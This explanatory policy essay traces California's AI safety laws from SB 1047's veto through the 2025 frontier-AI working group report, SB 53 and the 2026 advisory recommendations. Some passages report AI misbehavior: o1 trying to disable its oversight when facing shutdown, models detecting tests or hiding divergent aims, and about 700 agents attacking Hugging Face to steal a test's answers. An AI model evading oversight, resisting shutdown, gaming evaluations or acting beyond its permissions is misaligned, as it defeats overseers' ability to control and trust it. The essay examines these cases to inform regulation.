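Andreessen Horowitz was right about a different flaw in the July 3 text. That version set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and from 2027 a state agency could have set the compute threshold for it at any level. A small company that fine-tuned a model could have become a regulated developer without a new vote in the legislature. The $10 million minimum added in August fixed this.

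After that, the threshold was more likely to cover too little than too much. If developers learned to train equally capable models for $50 million, the bill would not have covered those models, and the agency could not have lowered the dollar figure to include them. Li could have used this to argue that the bill would not make anyone much safer, but it does not support her argument that the bill would burden small developers.

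### Bias and deepfakes

Li called it "most alarming" that SB 1047 did not deal with harms such as bias and deepfakes. She was right that the text left them out, both before and after the amendments. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment by Kohler (2024), Wald made a similar complaint, and Wiener answered that other bills covered many of those problems.

Li also wrote that the bill failed to address the issues "it was authored to solve". But Wiener wrote it to prevent mass casualties and very costly attacks, and Li's op-ed never discusses weapons, cyberattacks or AI systems acting on their own. Wald at least called the catastrophic risks unsubstantiated. Li's readers cannot tell whether she thought the risks were unreal, or real but better handled another way.

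Marcus objected that Li supported AI governance in general but offered no concrete proposal for the dangers the bill covered. Li had offered to work with Wiener on new legislation and asked for "uniform and well-reasoned rules", a reasonable start to a negotiation but not an alternative policy. The lack of an alternative is probably the biggest gap in the op-ed because Li, like Wald, never weighed the bill's costs against the disasters it might prevent.

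### Did Li have a conflict of interest?

Li had co-founded World Labs, an AI startup whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's most active opponents. According to Fortune (2024), the firm had already published an open letter warning that SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI", and its long letter to Wiener came four days before Li's op-ed. Neither the op-ed nor Fortune's note about Li mentioned World Labs. Kohler's analysis in September described her as "reportedly developing an AI startup".

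Fortune should have told readers about the company. It was more open about Bengio's reply, adding a note that Wiener's office had facilitated it.

There appears to be no public evidence that Andreessen Horowitz asked Li to write the op-ed or influenced what she wrote. Her financial interest in the bill is unclear. World Labs would have had a developer's duties only if it trained or fine-tuned a model above the thresholds. Otherwise, the bill could have affected it indirectly, for instance by reducing the supply of open models.

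Li's conflict of interest over her investors doesn't affect what the shutdown requirement covered, which anyone can check by reading the definition. Her forecast that developers would become defensive rests much more on her own judgment, so readers had good reason to want to know about her business interests. But Lofgren made much the same forecast and gave reasons that people can assess without trusting either of them.

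### The opposition in Congress

Lofgren's letter came one day after the op-ed and raised many of the same issues, including kill switches, open source and deepfakes. She did not cite Li, and opponents had been making several of these arguments for weeks, so the overlap does not show that Li persuaded her.

Li's influence is easier to see in how members of Congress responded. Brice reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and other members sided with Li, and that eight members urged Newsom to veto the bill. According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in an open letter. KQED also listed Representative Ro Khanna among the opponents. A well-known Stanford scientist was a much more useful ally than a venture capital firm for Democrats who wanted to oppose a safety bill from their own party.

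Pelosi faced questions about her motives too. Politico had reported that Wiener might run for her seat, possibly against her daughter Christine. Pelosi told KQED that her opposition had "nothing to do with elections". The state legislature passed the bill anyway, which left the decision to Newsom.

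## What followed the veto, and how far did California adopt the working group's advice?

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and thought California might have to act without Congress, but he objected to how the bill worked.

### Newsom's objections and the replies to them

Newsom argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law aimed at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". But this is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left models of every size without the bill's safeguards. A bad threshold can be hard to remove from a statute, though a state agency could have adjusted SB 1047's compute threshold.

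He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". But a general-purpose model has no single setting, since people can turn to the same chatbot for recipes or for help with a weapon. Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That summary understates the bill's audits and court orders, though the bill's duties did concern only critical harm.

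Newsom's last objection was that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of what AI systems can do and how quickly that is changing. This was a reasonable request, but AI companies hold much of the evidence, and SB 1047's testing and reporting duties would have led them to disclose some of it. Without such requirements, the state may wait a long time for that evidence.

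### The working group

Newsom asked three scholars to supply the analysis: Li, who had opposed SB 1047 in print less than two months earlier; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. Their group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, was to advise the state on using and governing generative AI, including guardrails against serious risks.

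The group released a draft on March 18, 2025. Its outside reviewers included Bengio, who had argued against Li in Fortune. The draft received more than 60 public comments, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. Some commenters thought the draft's comparisons with tobacco and oil companies were unfair to AI companies, which publish safety reports voluntarily. Others disagreed about compute thresholds, which some considered necessary and others nearly useless.

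The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared on June 17. It added new evidence of risk and sharpened its criticism of thresholds that rely on compute alone. Congress was then considering a spending bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Governor of California attacked when announcing the report in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025).

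Wald has no documented role in the report and is not among its leads, writers, senior advisors or named reviewers. He could have submitted a public comment, since the group summarized the comments without naming who sent them. The report does not represent HAI's position, because its contributors worked independently of their institutions.

### "Trust but verify" and the historical cases

The group called its approach "trust but verify". Developers understand their own models best, so the state should draw on their expertise but also make them disclose enough for outsiders to check their claims. The group did not support or oppose any particular bill. It drew its principles partly from the history of three industries.

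The working group used the early internet as an example of a missed opportunity. Engineers designed the network for a small, trusted community, although researchers were already warning about computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program intended to count the machines online, but it copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The student was convicted, but the weaknesses remained and became harder to fix as the network grew. The group concluded that governments should build in safety early.

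Its tobacco case is about companies that control the evidence. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and the companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they publicly emphasized doubt. They also lobbied successfully for a one-line warning on cigarette packs. A 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. The group concluded from this that disclosure is necessary but needs independent checks.

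Oil companies behaved similarly. Their researchers forecast global warming fairly accurately from the 1960s to the 1980s, while the companies stressed uncertainty in public. The working group used this example to argue that a simulation can be good evidence before the harm occurs, and that people outside the industry need to see such evidence.

Three shorter cases (pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts) are meant to show that an industry can prosper under regulation. As late as 1984, 65 percent of Americans in one poll opposed mandatory seat belt laws.

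The early warnings came true in all three main cases, so these cases cannot show how often such warnings are wrong. The group did not include a case in which governments restricted a technology for fear of a harm that never came. Some commenters had asked for more examples of failed policies. The cases do support the narrower conclusion that a company should not be the only judge of its own safety evidence.

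### What counted as evidence, and what had changed since the veto

Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence-based policy does not require waiting until people get hurt, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would cause great harm. They counted as evidence historical comparison, modeling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In one such test, OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its oversight in 5 percent of runs when given information indicating it would be shut down for pursuing its goal.

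They also told policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. But they did not say how strong a simulation or test result must be to justify a legal duty, so two people could accept their definition of evidence and still disagree about SB 1047.

The group thought the evidence for catastrophic risk had grown since the veto, including between its March draft and June report. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in one evaluation. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The evidence about loss of control was more tentative. Some models could detect when they were being tested, or appeared to share their developers' aims while pursuing different ones, but the group described these effects as "currently benign".

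Some of the same developments strengthened Newsom's objection to regulating models by size. Developers were getting better results by using more computing power when a model answered a question, and a training threshold does not count that use. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also shown that a strong model could need less computing power than before.

### What the group recommended

The group wanted developers to publish more about their training data, safety practices, security, pre-release testing and the effects of their models in use. It cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which major developers averaged 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects.

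Disclosure covers only what a developer knows and chooses to look for, so the group also wanted third-party evaluation. Many companies' terms of service prohibited outside safety research, and researchers who broke those terms risked losing their accounts or being sued. The group favored a "safe harbor", a legal protection for outside researchers who test models in the public interest.

The group suggested that lawmakers consider whistleblower protections that cover contractors as well as employees, and that apply to warnings about dangers that don't involve breaking the law. The second suggestion is important because a company can legally ignore its own safety policy.

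Incident reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The group advised starting with a narrow list of reportable harms, because too many minor reports could hide the serious ones, and revising the list as officials learned more. It also warned that companies often underreport, even when the law requires reports, and that an agency needs staff to investigate the reports it receives.

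The group compared four kinds of threshold:

- **Properties of the developer**, such as its number of employees. These can miss a small company with a dangerous model and catch a large one that is barely involved in AI.
- **Cost**, including training compute. A developer can estimate compute before training, but it is a weak measure of risk. The group would use it, if at all, as a first filter.
- **Properties of the model**, such as how well it finds software vulnerabilities. These are closer to the actual danger, but reliable tests are scarce.
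- **Impact**, such as the number of users. This is known only after release, and the developer of an open-weight model may never know it.

The group proposed no license for frontier models and no new liability rule. It mostly discussed what happens when other rules are missing and people sue, the evidence emerges late, and companies pay heavily. It thought verified disclosure could reduce careful developers' exposure to lawsuits. That leaves open who should pay if a developer discloses everything and its model still causes a disaster, which was one of the main disputes over SB 1047.

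### From the report to SB 53

Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and CalCompute. On July 9, 2025, he cited the working group when he expanded the bill to require transparency from the largest developers, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Assembly passed the final version 45–7, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after his veto. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

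| | SB 1047, final text | Working group's report | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Redacted safety protocol and audit reports | Broad public disclosure, from training data to effects in use | Safety framework, plus a transparency report for each new frontier model |
| Audits | Yearly, from 2026 | Third-party evaluation and a safe harbor for testers | None required |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users, narrow at first | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
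| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop models it controls | No recommendation | No requirement |
| Liability | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | No new rule | No duty of care to prevent harm |
| Penalties | 10 to 30 percent of training compute cost, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | No figure | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Thresholds | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Compute only as a first filter | More than 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |

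California adopted the disclosure and incident-reporting advice fairly closely, but it followed the advice on thresholds only in part and did not adopt the safe harbor. Its threshold combines compute with the developer's revenue, and the group had warned about measures based on the developer. The combination avoids covering a large company that only experiments with AI, but it also leaves out a small company that trains a dangerous model.

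Before the final vote, legislators also dropped mandatory outside audits and cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier committee version had set the revenue threshold at only $100 million, according to the California Assembly. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

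Whistleblower protection shrank as well. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualified. The final law protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors and engineers in other departments who notice a problem may not qualify, although SB 1047 would have covered both.

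### Is SB 53 too weak?

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. According to a California Legislature analysis, developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, but the state does not prescribe how. A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a fine, so SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, but a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

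The fines are also small for the companies involved. One million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any developer subject to the main duties. For the $150 million model in the earlier example, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 15 times as large. But the state can fine a developer under SB 53 before anyone gets hurt, which makes the smaller penalty easier to use.

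The first serious test of SB 53 was the Hugging Face attack in the summer of 2026. According to Mission Local, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

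The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident, which, according to a California Assembly analysis, includes stolen weights or a loss of control only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law uses that term only for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A fourth category covers some models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An attack that injures nobody can therefore go unreported even if it reveals a serious failure of control.

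This happened partly because California followed the working group's advice to begin with a narrow list. The group had also advised officials to update the list as they learned, so the fair criticism is that California limited it too closely to injuries and left out near misses. SB 1047 would have come closer to covering the attack, because it required reports of a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener now thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

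OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposed definition of such incidents covered only conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise confidential information. That would include another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not a model that escaped its test environment and did something else.

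### Does it still burden developers?

The opposite complaint is that complying with even a disclosure law takes developers time and money, especially if every state writes its own. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so a company cannot follow California's 15-day rule everywhere.

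These costs are probably modest for companies this large, which can reuse much of the same safety documentation. The working group had argued that disclosure adds little expense when a company already produces the information for its own use. OpenAI's request for a broader law also suggests that it found the existing one tolerable, although a company that has just caused an incident has other reasons to welcome regulation.

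*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Singer, Cuéllar and ten others, defended SB 53 as a first step that lets the state gather evidence before choosing stricter rules. Several of them had also worked on the 2025 report, and Cuéllar had since moved to Anthropic, so their assessment is not impartial. Their argument is sensible if the law brings in that evidence, but it did not in its first big test, because nobody had to file a report.

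### The 2026 advisory group

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules, including independent checks of developers' safety frameworks and a "kill switch". Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that some of these ideas came from the bill Newsom had vetoed. Five days after the order, Newsom named four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who had reviewed the 2025 draft; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor affiliated with HAI. Neither Wald nor any of the three leaders of the first group is among them. Reich called for "robust frameworks of independent assessment" in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026).

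The state published its recommendations on November 18, after its Government Operations Agency consulted the four advisers. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The recommendations go further in several ways than SB 1047, which would have let developers write their own protocols and would have given no state official the power to shut down a model without going to court.

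These are still only proposals. Newsom had recently signed two laws on auditing, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verifiers, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029.

Illinois has already gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, described it as the first state law to require such audits. SB 1047 would have started yearly audits in California two years earlier.
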